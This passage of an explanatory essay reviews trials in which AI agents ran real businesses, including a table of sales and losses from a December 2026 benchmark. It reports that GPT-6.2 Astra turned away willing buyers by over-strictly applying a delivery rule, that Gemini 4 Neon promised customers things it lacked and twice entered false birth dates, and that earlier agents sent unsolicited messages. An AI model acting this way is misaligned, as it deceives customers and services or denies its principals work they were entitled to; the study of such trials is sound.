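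GPT-5.6 Sol was more restrained. It sent 20 messages offering to improve people's websites and got no response. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier trial in which the same model took over a working phone app for 24 hours. The model spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue.

### Fifteen businesses in December 2026

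The newest trial with real businesses, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, was published on 5 December 2026 and used the strongest public models. Three models each started five companies, and all fifteen lost money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each company had $1,000, a bank account, email, web hosting and a little over three days.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per company |
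|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128.00 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least money because it was the least active. It spent only $65 per company on advertising and applied a 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away willing buyers. Gemini 4 Neon, by contrast, promised customers things it did not yet have. It also twice entered false birth dates on sign-up forms, which Claude Fable 5.2 refused to do.

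Claude came closer to a profit than its average loss suggests. Its five companies took in about $698 and lost $1,013 in total, so they must have spent about $1,711. According to Faisal, 1.7% of clicks on Claude's ads led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,642, and the companies would nearly have broken even. This estimate assumes that the extra orders cost nothing to deliver, and it excludes the cost of running the model.

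The rules banned unsolicited messages, and all twelve sales came through Google's advertising. The ban prevented the kind of spam that Bottleneck Labs' agents sent, but it also means the trial provides little evidence of how well the newest models negotiate with a supplier or persuade a company they have researched.

### Weak judgment or missing knowledge

Most of the failures in Project Vend's first phase came from the poor judgment of an early 2025 model, and knowing more about suppliers would not have prevented them. Claudius had received the $100 offer for Irn-Bru, for example, and could have looked up the price. Anthropic suspects that many mistakes in both phases happened because the models were trained to be helpful and so made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Later models will not necessarily have this fault. GPT-6.2 Astra clearly had a different one, since it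 turned buyers away.

The reply explains less about the eggs in Stockholm, where the model lacked a fact about one particular kitchen. A better model might have asked about the stove before ordering, but it would still have needed the answer. The onion contract is harder to classify because the law is a famous oddity that the models had probably come across in training, so they may have had the relevant knowledge and failed to apply it.

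The required checks in the second phase don't settle the question either. Anthropic describes such procedures as "a kind of institutional memory", and these recorded a lesson that Claudius had not reliably learned by itself. They also made good judgment less necessary, since an agent that must look up the cost before quoting a price doesn't have to think of doing so itself.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Testers could have an older and a newer model run the same business, each with and without a file in which an experienced buyer describes how every supplier behaves. If the newer model did well without the file, judgment would be the main problem. If both models did badly without it and well with it, the main problem would be lack of knowledge. A simulation such as *Vending-Bench 2* would suit this test, because its designers know which suppliers are dishonest and could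 write an accurate file.
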